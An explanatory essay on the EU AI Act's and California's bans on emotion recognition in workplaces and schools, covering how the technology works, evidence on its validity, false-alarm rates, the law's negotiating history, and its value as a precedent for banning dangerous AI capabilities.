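# Bans on emotion recognition at work and in school, and what they teach about prohibiting dangerous AI capabilities

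## What is emotion recognition, and what would it mean to ban a capability?

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer what people feel from data such as their face on a webcam, their voice on the phone, their typing rhythm or their pulse. Vendors also call it "emotion AI" or "affective computing", and their customers include employers, recruiters, schools and game studios. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned it at work and in education since 2 February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. California's legislature took up a workplace ban in 2026.

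These bans also interest researchers and policymakers who want legal limits on the dangerous abilities of the most advanced AI models, such as help with biological weapons, and who have few precedents to study. The AI Act was the first law to draw "red lines" for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and its short list of prohibitions includes emotion recognition at work and in school. How useful the ban is as a precedent depends on what it forbids. A capability is what a system can do, whatever its maker built it for. Banning emotion recognition as a capability would mean banning any system that can read emotions, and neither the EU nor California has gone that far.

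### From a face to a score

An emotion recognition product starts with a signal, usually video of a face or the sound of a voice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1883* (2026), a bill on workplace surveillance, also lists heart rate and skin conductance. The office-pod maker Framery has tested chairs with biosensors that measure heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Other tools need no sensor because they run sentiment analysis on chat messages between colleagues.

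The software then reduces the signal to features, which are numbers a model can use. For a face, these might be the positions of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and how they move from frame to frame. For a voice, they are pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, and for typing, they are the intervals between keystrokes. In many newer systems, a neural network learns features from the raw image or sound instead of using hand-picked ones.

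The next part is the model, which its developers train on many recordings that people have labeled with terms such as "angry" or "amused". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. For a new recording, the model returns a probability for each label (say 0.6 for amusement and 0.3 for boredom) or a single score for something like friendliness. Many vendors take their labels from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of six basic emotions, which other scientists have disputed for decades.

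Training rewards only agreement with the labels. If labellers write "angry" whenever they see a scowl, a model can match their labels almost perfectly and still be wrong about a man who scowls because he is concentrating. The term "emotion inference" is therefore useful, because it means concluding from data about a person that they feel something, whether or not the conclusion is true. Lawmakers can ban such inferences without first establishing how often the inferences are correct.

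Finally, the system shows someone a result. Ellen Cushing, a writer at The Atlantic, ran a commercial service called MorphCast on her own face during a meeting with her boss. According to The Decoder, the service classified her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", though occasionally "impatient". Products for employers send such results to a manager, often with an alert. Clients of Teramind, which sells employee monitoring software, can set thresholds for alerts about "toxic" tone or language.

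### Call centres, job interviews and classrooms

Call centres are the best-documented case. The insurer MetLife has for years used Cogito, software now sold by Verint, to analyse its agents' voices for energy, pace and tone. If an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup pops up on the screen, according to Tech Brew. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 1883, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the system also reports to supervisors which agents received the most suggestions. Although this is a sponsor's account, it fits Ameenah Salaam's statement on behalf of unionised call-centre workers, which says that Cogito and similar tools coach agents during calls and also send flags to managers on live dashboards. So the software's inference about an agent's voice is used to coach the agent and also counts against them.

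The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that Imentiv AI, a start-up in Cupertino, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their facial expressions and tone of voice. Although candidates are not yet employees, the European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment and probation, at least on paper, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

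Schools use the technology to track pupils' attention and mood. For example, 4 Little Trees, made by the Hong Kong company Find Solution AI, uses the computer's camera to track the movements of a pupil's facial muscles during online lessons, assigns emotions such as happiness or anger, and produces reports for the teacher. In its submission to the Dutch data protection authority, *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the privacy group EPIC lists education among the sectors already using such systems.

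Nobody seems to have good figures on how common emotion recognition itself is. The closest come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, published in February 2025 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 55% of firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD.

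Those percentages are a loose upper bound for one kind of use. The OECD's category covers tools that monitor the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", whether or not they use AI. A firm that searches emails for forbidden words would count, but one that films faces would not unless it also monitored what people said. The OECD survey was published the same week the EU ban took effect, so the low European figure can hardly be a result of the ban. A newer survey of EU workers, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), found that cameras monitor the activities of 14% of workers, but its summary gives no figure for emotion recognition.

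### Where emotion recognition sits in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet duties such as documentation and human oversight. A third tier carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves the rest largely unregulated. An important difference in drafting, which the Future of Privacy Forum points out, is that the high-risk chapter classifies systems, while Article 5 prohibits practices that involve systems.

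Emotion recognition appears in all three of the upper tiers. It is prohibited at work and in education. Elsewhere it is high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. Anyone who uses a permitted system must also inform the people exposed to it. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* explains that this duty applies in addition to the high-risk rules.

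In a call centre, emotion recognition with the same microphone, features and model can be either high-risk or prohibited, depending on whose voice it analyses. The European Commission's guidance page *Biometrics* includes, among its examples of high-risk systems, software that analyses the pitch, tone and volume of customers' voices, for instance to find the moment when an angry caller should go to a human agent. If the company uses the same software on its agents, that use is prohibited unless it has a medical or safety reason.

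The definition of emotion can also make one feature of a product legal and another illegal. The European Commission treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so a system that warns a drowsy driver does not count as emotion recognition. On that reading, the coffee cup icon that software at MetLife shows call-center agents who sound tired might be lawful in Europe, but a prompt from the same software to sound happier probably would not be.

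The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a Dutch insurer licensed Verint's call software, Verint would be the provider and the insurer would be the deployer. An insurer that wrote and used its own software would be both.

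### Six places to attach a ban

A legislature that wants to act against emotion recognition can attach its ban at several points:

- Development: it could forbid anyone to train a model that assigns emotions to faces, even in a laboratory that sells nothing.
- Release: it could permit the research and forbid companies to sell the resulting system or give it away.
- Intended purpose: it could forbid products that their makers market for reading emotions, and leave alone a video-call program that could do the same but that nobody sells for it.
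- Data: it could forbid inferences from face, voice and pulse, and allow inferences from written messages.
- Setting: it could let a game studio measure how frustrated its players are and forbid an employer to measure the same thing in its staff.
- Safeguards: it could forbid the release of a general-purpose chatbot that will describe an employee's mood from a photograph, unless the maker has taken adequate steps to block such requests.

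Real laws combine several of these approaches, and the choice determines whom the law binds and what an inspector has to prove. A ban on development would require testing inside firms and universities to find out what models can do before they are released. A ban by intended purpose is far easier to check, because the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It is also easier to avoid, because a provider can rewrite those documents without changing the software. A ban by setting depends less on how the provider describes the product, but somebody has to find out what happens in a very large number of workplaces. Under a rule about safeguards, regulators have to decide how much protection is enough, and the answer keeps changing as methods for getting around safeguards improve.

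Bans also block harmless uses, and a ban on developing the ability, at the top of the list, blocks the most. It would rule out a smartwatch that alerts its own wearer that she seems sad, along with the surveillance of call-centre agents.

The EU's ban and California's AB 1883 both target practices in a setting, not the ability to read emotions. The EU's prohibition covers both the sale and the use of systems, but only for inferring emotions at work or in education. A company in Milan may build a system that assigns emotions to faces, improve it and sell it to game studios. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before release. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this boundary unclear in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). They count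 "in-house development" as a way of putting a system into service, which the Act does cover, so an employer that builds a tool for its own staff may find it hard to tell when the law starts to apply.

California lawmakers faced the choice between banning a technology and banning a practice when they drafted AB 1883. An earlier version would have prohibited employers from using certain technologies, including emotion recognition, on their workers. Business groups objected that a blanket prohibition would cover tools that detect shouting or calls for help, and local governments worried that it would cover security cameras and ID badges. Amendments in April 2026 replaced most of the prohibition with a list of banned practices, such as inferring a worker's emotional state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that employers could still use surveillance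 technology for other purposes. Almost any attempt to ban a technology with many uses will meet similar objections, and the obvious way to answer them is to narrow the ban to a practice.

The EU has since moved somewhat closer to banning a capability itself, though for a different technology. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for that purpose, or by releasing, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, a system whose design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible. The legal test therefore covers what a system can do as well as what it is intended for. Even so, the recitals, which explain the law's aims, state that the ban should not stop providers from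 developing the technical capability to generate images. The AI Act has no such safeguards test for emotion recognition.

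## Does emotion recognition work, and does the case for a ban depend on it?

Recital 44 of the AI Act gives two kinds of reason for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and education. The tools rest on weak science, and employers and schools hold power over the people whose emotions they would be reading. More accurate tools would weaken the first reason, but they would make the problem worse if employers should not have this information at all.

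The recital's scientific reason is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a psychology review, found the same three shortcomings in research on facial expressions.

### What faces reveal

The five authors, who include a computer-vision researcher, tested what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each show on the face in a pattern regular enough to diagnose the emotion. They reviewed two bodies of research. In one, experimenters provoke an emotion, for instance with a film clip, check what the participant feels, and record which facial muscles move. In the other, people look at faces and say what they see in them.

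Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the face that supposedly goes with it. One meta-analysis in the review pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett put the figure for anger at about 25% in a press release from the Waisman Center (2019) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay on the same evidence, gives about 35%, perhaps because it also counts people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. At either rate, software that looks for scowls would miss most angry people.

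Specificity concerns the opposite mistake, which is reading an emotion into a face when the person doesn't feel it. People also scowl when they are concentrating, so a company that sells software to detect anger from scowls needs to know how often this happens. Barrett and colleagues could not tell, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion linked to it. They do note that people who are not happy can deliberately produce a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. They also cite a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won, in which only eight smiled this way, all while interacting with somebody.

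The findings also generalize poorly across cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to express fear as a threat. Much of the apparent agreement about faces comes from experiments in which people match a face to a word from a short list, and agreement drops when they can answer freely. This is a problem for developers, because labellers who sort training images into six basic emotions also choose from a short list.

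Sensors that measure the body, such as a chair meant to detect nervousness, have much the same problem as cameras. According to the review, an angry person's skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises during other emotions.

Facial movements carry some information about emotion, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. Barrett and colleagues think a system might do better if it combined many signals, took the situation into account and learned each person's habits. They object to inferring emotion from facial movements alone, which they call premature "no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms".

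### What the other side says

According to Barrett and colleagues, defenders of basic emotions explain the low figures by saying that each emotion has a typical expression, but people suppress it, follow social rules about what to display, or use a local variant of it. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes a middle position, arguing that fear, anger, surprise, joy, sadness and disgust each have an accompanying expression, while jealousy, envy and regret seem to have none of their own, so observers may need context to recognise them.

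Even if this defence is right, it does little to help an employer. An insurance agent who smiles through an abusive call may well be hiding an angry face, but the camera still records a smile. Jobs often have rules about which emotions to show, so the defence implies that the tools will do badly at work in particular.

A few months before the review, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) proposed a different theory in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*. They suggested that each facial movement reflects the person's judgement about the situation, and that observers infer those judgements before naming an emotion. If so, developers should track a face over time instead of matching a still image to a template.

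In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers gave actors detailed scenarios and coded the actors' facial expressions. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

Some researchers who build and test the software have responded by claiming less. *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a collection of face videos, avoids the term "emotion recognition" and notes that an expression need not reflect what somebody feels. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) says that its ratings capture how observers perceive a face. AI models have become good at this more modest task of predicting what an observer would say.

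### Current models agree with observers

Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take images and text, on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. For each emotion, they asked the model whether the face expressed it and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as its rating. They then measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553, and all eleven models scored higher than the experts did with each other.

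These were fairly small models that anyone can download. Such models had done very badly in earlier tests, partly because of the prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance with the benchmark's original prompt, which required exactly 25 emotions for every face. The same model scored 0.432 with a prompt that dropped this requirement and included examples.

In a harder comparison, the average of three experts predicts the fourth. That average scored 0.563, and only one model beat it. The more serious limit is that the test can measure only whether a model agrees with the experts, because an image generator made the portraits and nobody in them felt anything. On all 40 emotions, the experts' agreement with each other was just 0.202.

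Results on video are worse. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, found that general models performed worse than specialised ones. In a pilot test for *EmoS* (2026), a newer benchmark, Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni Flash each chose the right label out of seven less than 70% of the time. Here too, human annotators decided which label was right.

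Often there may be no single right label for an expression. Azari and colleagues asked 203 people to act out emojis, transferred their movements to synthetic faces, and showed each of the 2,111 resulting videos to about 30 viewers. The viewers' agreement on the best label was only 0.305, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers could also shift a model's reading by giving it a personality. When told to be unfriendly and dominant, one model described an expression as more desperate and annoyed. An employer could therefore change how such a model reads staff by rewriting its instructions, without altering the model itself.

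### They do worse at what people feel

An employer who buys emotion recognition presumably wants to know how workers feel, and the results are weaker on that question. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), researchers had a vision-language model describe the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions were close in meaning to those of human observers, with a similarity score of 0.860. In a second study, they compared its descriptions with the participants' own reports, and similarity fell to 0.693. Some of the gap may come from memory, since participants reported their emotions only after the task.

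In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) ran a stricter test on speech. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for activation (how calm or excited the speaker sounds) and valence (how negative or positive). They then tested the models on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately after speaking. They scored the predictions using a correlation that also penalises values for being too high or too low, where 1 is a perfect match. For activation, a voice model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings.

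The human listeners did no better. Agreement between their ratings and the speakers' own reports was about zero for activation and 0.3 for valence. A model trained on listeners' ratings will tend to miss the same things they do.

However, the best scores for valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, and fell to near zero on unimportant material in the same monologues. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to identify the significant passages, and they want experts to check that step. If the pattern holds, it is uncomfortable for the workplace, because the software would reveal little about an agent's mood on a routine call but a good deal about her mood on a call she takes after bad news from home.

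Text shows a similar gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. They then scored language models and human readers against those labels using F1, which combines the share of a reader's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the reader found. Language models scored 0.40, people of the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer scored 0.28. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The writers labelled what they thought a post expressed, which is a little easier to detect than what they felt.

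Scores for voice need similar care, because a system that seems to detect anger in a voice may mostly be detecting angry words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that speech datasets differ in how much the transcript alone reveals the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this.

Self-reports are imperfect too. Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, or lack the words for it. So nobody can check the software against a definitive record of what people feel, and a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" means little until the vendor says whose judgement the software agreed with.

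### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose, generously, that such an answer key existed and that a vendor had built a good detector of distress. An employer with 10,000 workers installs it. On a given day, 5% of them, or 500 people, are seriously distressed. The detector flags 80% of the distressed workers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other workers unflagged (its specificity).

It flags 400 of the 500 distressed workers. It also flags 10% of the other 9,500, which is 950 people. Of 1,350 alarms, 950 are false, or about 70%. In general, the share of false alarms is

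(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) + sensitivity × prevalence],

where prevalence is the share of workers who are really distressed. All the inputs here are assumptions, but the result depends on them in a predictable way:

| Workers in distress | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 400 | 950 | 70% |
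| 1% | 90% | 80 | 990 | 93% |
| 5% | 99% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 1% | 99% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

The assumed sensitivity of 80% is generous. If distress showed on the face only 22% of the time, as emotions did in the meta-analysis, even a perfect reader of faces would find 110 of the 500 people in distress. The 90% specificity is close to a guess, because most studies of faces leave specificity out.

False alarms add up when the detector runs every day. If its errors were random, about 88% of workers who were never distressed would trigger at least one false alarm in 20 working days. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the man who scowls when he concentrates. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1883, the California Federation of Labor Unions similarly warned that software may miss cultural differences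 in expression and tag some ways of speaking as "aggressive".

A high share of false alarms is not enough to justify a ban. Doctors accept it in screening programmes, where a second test catches the mistakes and the first result does the patient little harm. An employer has no second test for distress except to ask the worker, who may have good reasons not to answer. The harm then depends on how the employer uses the result. A false alarm is a nuisance if it leads to a private offer of help, but it could prevent a promotion if it goes into a performance review.

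### The effort of looking right

People also change their behaviour when software monitors them. Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for the work of producing the feelings a job demands, or at least the appearance of them. Call-centre agents already do a lot of this for customers, and software that coaches them during calls gives them a reason to display the right emotions to the software as well.

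Barrett and colleagues found that the faces people made on request were closer to stereotyped expressions of emotion than the faces they made spontaneously. Software that looks for these stereotypes would therefore tend to score a worker who acts cheerful higher than one who is quietly content.

Children learn early to hide their feelings. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschoolers who had been promised a reward unwrapped something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. With an unfamiliar adult smiling at them, they made themselves smile and say thank you. Pupils who can do that at four can presumably learn to look attentive for a webcam, and a teacher who relied on the resulting report would learn which pupils were good at looking attentive.

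The complaints in the California record come from unions and privacy groups that supported the bill. They are good evidence of what workers' representatives object to, but weaker evidence of how many workers have been harmed.

### What if the tools were right?

Many of those complaints would apply even if the detector were perfectly accurate. The group Oakland Privacy told the committee that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". It argued that workers' agreement to provide services gives employers no claim on their thoughts and feelings. The unions worried that employers would monitor sentiment to find out who might organise. They cited Perceptyx, a company that analyses employee surveys and that, they said, claims it could build a "union vulnerability index". An accurate index would be far more useful than an inaccurate one to an employer who wanted to prevent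 workers from unionising.

The power argument for a ban does not depend on error rates. Employers already decide pay and dismissal, and schools decide grades. Information about feelings adds to that power. A worker who dislikes being monitored can rarely just leave, and a pupil usually can't leave at all. Their consent also means little when refusing might count against them.

Managers and teachers have always watched faces, and nobody proposes to forbid a good supervisor from noticing that someone is upset. The obvious objection to a ban is that software does the same thing. I think the best answer is that software can monitor far more people and keep a record of what it detects.

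Software can score every call and keep the scores for years, whereas a supervisor sees a few people for part of the day and forgets most of it. A worker also can't explain herself to software as she could to a person. But these are objections to continuous monitoring and record-keeping, so they would apply equally to software that tracked pauses or typing speed. The power argument needs another reason to single out emotions, and Oakland Privacy's reason is that feelings are unusually private.

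Business groups raised a more practical objection, telling the California committee that employers have legitimate uses for these tools, such as detecting unsafe driving or flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They were open to limits on when an employer may use the results against a worker. Such limits would prevent some of the harm from false alarms, but would do less for a worker who doesn't want her employer to know how she feels.

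The scope of the EU's ban fits the argument about power better than the argument that the tools don't work. If they didn't work, there would be little reason to allow them for medical and safety purposes, where mistakes can be dangerous, or to let companies use them on customers. A ban limited to work and school makes more sense as a rule about what employers and schools may learn about workers and students. Even as such a rule, it leaves gaps, because an employer can learn much the same from written messages, which the ban doesn't cover, as from a voice.

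The argument for banning emotion recognition because it is inaccurate is getting weaker. The claim that software can't match a human observer is already weak. The claim that it can't detect what people feel is still fairly strong, but it depends on evidence that better models or more personal data could overturn.

In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that some limits on emotion recognition will remain however much the technology improves. Inoshita treats the meaning of an emotion as the whole distribution of labels that observers would give it. Adding observers can reduce some of the uncertainty about that distribution, but some ambiguity always remains, and a model's confidence is not evidence that it has resolved that ambiguity. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover, and concludes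 that the person who has the emotion should have the final say on what it means.

That is a good reason not to let software overrule a worker about her own feelings, but a weaker reason for a ban. An employer who passes over an agent because she is probably unhappy needs only a useful guess and does not have to claim the final say on how she feels. Inoshita's limit also concerns disagreement among observers, so it does not rule out a model that predicts what the agent herself would report.

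People who want to prohibit dangerous AI capabilities fear that the systems will work, so the argument that emotion recognition fails doesn't help them use the ban as a precedent. The power argument at least has the right form, because it gets stronger as the technology improves.

### Does the law treat bad science as real?

Critics can also object to the law's vocabulary. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to replace "emotion recognition" with "emotion inference" and "accuracy" with "agreement", because the usual terms imply that there is an emotion in the face to recognise. The AI Act uses the usual terms, even though its recitals express doubt about the science. Regulating these products as "emotion recognition systems" might give them undeserved credibility.

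Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, make a similar argument about AI agents, with the AI Act as their main example. They say that psychological words carry hidden assumptions into governance, including the one disputed in emotion recognition, that outward behaviour expresses inner states.

This seems mistaken as a criticism of the ban. The Act defines these systems by their purpose, which is to identify or infer emotions. A system can have that purpose and fail at it, so banning such systems does not imply that they work.

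The objection has more force where the Act permits emotion recognition, since the technology then counts as high-risk and must meet an accuracy requirement. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out what certification might involve, using software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the model, made it more accurate and fairer across demographic groups, and found that it met the criteria they examined in a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue cannot establish compliance with the Act, and the official European standards were still unfinished. Unless those standards require a comparison with what people say they feel, a company could meet the accuracy requirement with software that only reproduces its labellers' judgements.

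## Why did the EU ban it at work and in school but not elsewhere?

The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but still allows border guards to use it, even though a border guard can have far more power over an asylum seeker than a manager has over a call-centre agent. An employer's power over its staff is a good reason to keep it from reading their emotions, but it doesn't explain why the ban covers only work and education. The EU institutions settled on this scope while negotiating the law between April 2021 and December 2023.

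### The Commission proposed disclosure

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal did not ban emotion recognition anywhere. In most settings, it would only have required users of the technology to tell people about it.

The Commission was stricter about policing and migration. It classed polygraphs and tools that detect a person's emotional state as high-risk when police or migration authorities used them.

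Employers and schools were on the same list for other reasons. The Commission's original wording, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), classed AI for hiring, promoting and monitoring staff as high-risk because it could affect careers and livelihoods. It also classed AI that decided on admissions or evaluated tests as high-risk. Software that scored job candidates' faces would therefore have been high-risk as a recruitment tool, whatever it measured. But software that tracked pupils' moods during lessons would probably have needed only a notice.

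The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in school, but the first draft singled out only its use by police and border authorities, which the final Act permits.

Rights groups objected that summer. Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Recommendations on the Commission’s AI Regulation Proposal* (2021) put emotion recognition under the heading "Limited risk systems (supposedly)". Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the definition of emotion recognition inadequate. Access Now also wanted more prohibitions and a mechanism for updating them.

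### Data protection authorities wanted a general ban

EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), adopted that June, went further. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted the law to prohibit it in every setting, except for well-specified health or research purposes, for instance for patients, and only with safeguards.

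The opinion contains very little argument for such a sweeping proposal. It covers emotions in a single sentence, which doesn't mention employers or schools. The passages just before that sentence suggest two reasons. First, the authorities thought human dignity was at stake when a computer classifies people by their future behaviour. Second, they recommended banning AI systems of unproven scientific validity and gave the polygraph as their example, citing the Commission's entries for police and migration authorities.

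European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the opinion. Its *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* called it the strongest stance yet and noted that the Commission had classed many of the most harmful uses only as high-risk.

A general ban would have covered far more than employers and police. A game studio that measures its players' frustration would have had to stop, even if every player had agreed.

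### Parliament picked four settings

The European Parliament took a middle course. In May 2023, two of its committees voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education, as Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act* (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted its amendments to the Act on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

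Parliament's reasons were mostly scientific. The final Act's criticisms of the technology's reliability, specificity and generalisability come from Parliament's recital 26c. In that recital, Parliament argued that unreliable readings, and the abuse that could follow from them, were a particular danger in policing, border control, work and school. It did not mention an imbalance of power. Recital 44 of the final Act includes that argument but no longer covers police and borders.

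Parliament wanted to classify all other emotion recognition as high-risk, which was stricter than the duty to inform that the Commission had proposed but well short of a general ban. It also wanted a broader definition of emotion recognition that would have covered thoughts and states of mind, groups as well as individuals, and data about bodily signals whether or not the data could identify anyone.

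### The agreement of December 2023

Parliament then had to reach agreement with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 had contained no ban on emotion recognition. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at Access Now, said the Council wanted a much wider range of exceptions than Parliament, according to Computer Weekly.

The compromise banned emotion recognition at work and in education, added the exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and left the technology legal for police and border authorities. The European Parliament reported approving the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

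| Setting | Commission, April 2021 | EDPB and EDPS, June 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and education | Duty to inform; high-risk for decisions such as hiring | Ban, except for health or research | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Police and borders | High-risk | Ban, except for health or research | Ban | High-risk |
| Elsewhere, such as shops and games | Duty to inform | Ban, except for health or research | High-risk | High-risk, with a duty to inform |

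The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the published texts show what each side gave up but not what it got in return. Parliament gave up the bans it wanted on emotion recognition in policing and border control, and the Act kept the Commission's definition of an emotion recognition system word for word. The Council accepted a ban at work and in school that it hadn't asked for.

The exceptions also changed. The data protection authorities' list included health and research. The Act kept health but added safety, a reason that employers can easily give. It also dropped research, which matters less because the Act doesn't cover research before a system's release.

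### The case for the narrower ban

The most convincing defence of the narrower ban is that consent means little from workers and pupils, who can't easily refuse, but more from somebody playing a game, who can switch it off. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives unequal relationships as the main reason for limiting the ban to work and education. A general ban would also stop people from choosing to use the technology where they could refuse it without consequence. Customers fall somewhere in between, since a person with an insurance claim can't easily take it to another insurer.

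Medical benefits are a weaker reason to limit the ban to two settings. Emotion recognition might help a therapist, but a general ban could have included the health exception that the data protection authorities had already proposed.

Other laws also protect people outside the two settings. The EDPB and EDPS stressed that a high-risk system is not automatically lawful, because it may still break data protection law. In 2022, for example, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken that law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. It also wanted a separate assessment for employees because of their subordinate position.

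None of this explains why police and border authorities may use the technology, since suspects and migrants can rarely refuse. The usual argument for police powers is that they prevent serious harm, and that courts supervise the police more closely than anyone supervises an employer. A tool that spotted travellers about to commit violence would be worth having if it were reliable, but Parliament had proposed the ban because it doubted that the technology worked.

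The EU could also have attached conditions to emotion recognition by police, as it did with live facial recognition. The Commission's proposal let police use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, and normally required prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The final Act kept such conditions for live facial recognition, but emotion recognition by police only has to meet the general duties for high-risk systems.

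National governments also closely guard their control over policing. The Commission's rules on live facial recognition rested on a different treaty article from most of the law, and special protocols exempted Ireland and Denmark from some of them. A ban on emotion recognition by police would probably have raised the same difficulty, but this can't have been decisive, because the EU restricted live facial recognition anyway.

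### Suspects and migrants

Civil society groups argue that the compromise left out people who need protection just as much. In their joint position, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, list emotion recognition in migration and policing among the Act's serious gaps. They also object to the "opaque" health and safety exceptions and to EU companies' freedom to export systems they may not sell at home.

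The groups have a strong case, because both of the Act's reasons for the ban apply at least as well at a border. A traveller who refuses a test may not get in, and an asylum seeker may face deportation to a dangerous country. If people from different cultures express emotions differently, as recital 44 assumes, an airport is one of the worst places to interpret those expressions.

False alarms would also be more common there, because very few travellers are doing anything wrong. If one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler, a detector that flags 80% of smugglers and 10% of everyone else would flag 80 smugglers and 9,990 innocent people out of 100,000 travellers. Border officers could search the luggage of everyone flagged, so some of those mistakes would cause only a delay, but a mistaken judgement that an asylum seeker is lying is much harder to correct.

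Police may not have to tell suspects that an emotion recognition system has analysed them. Article 50(3) of the Act gives people, such as callers to an insurance company, a right to know when such a system is used on them, but makes an exception where the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

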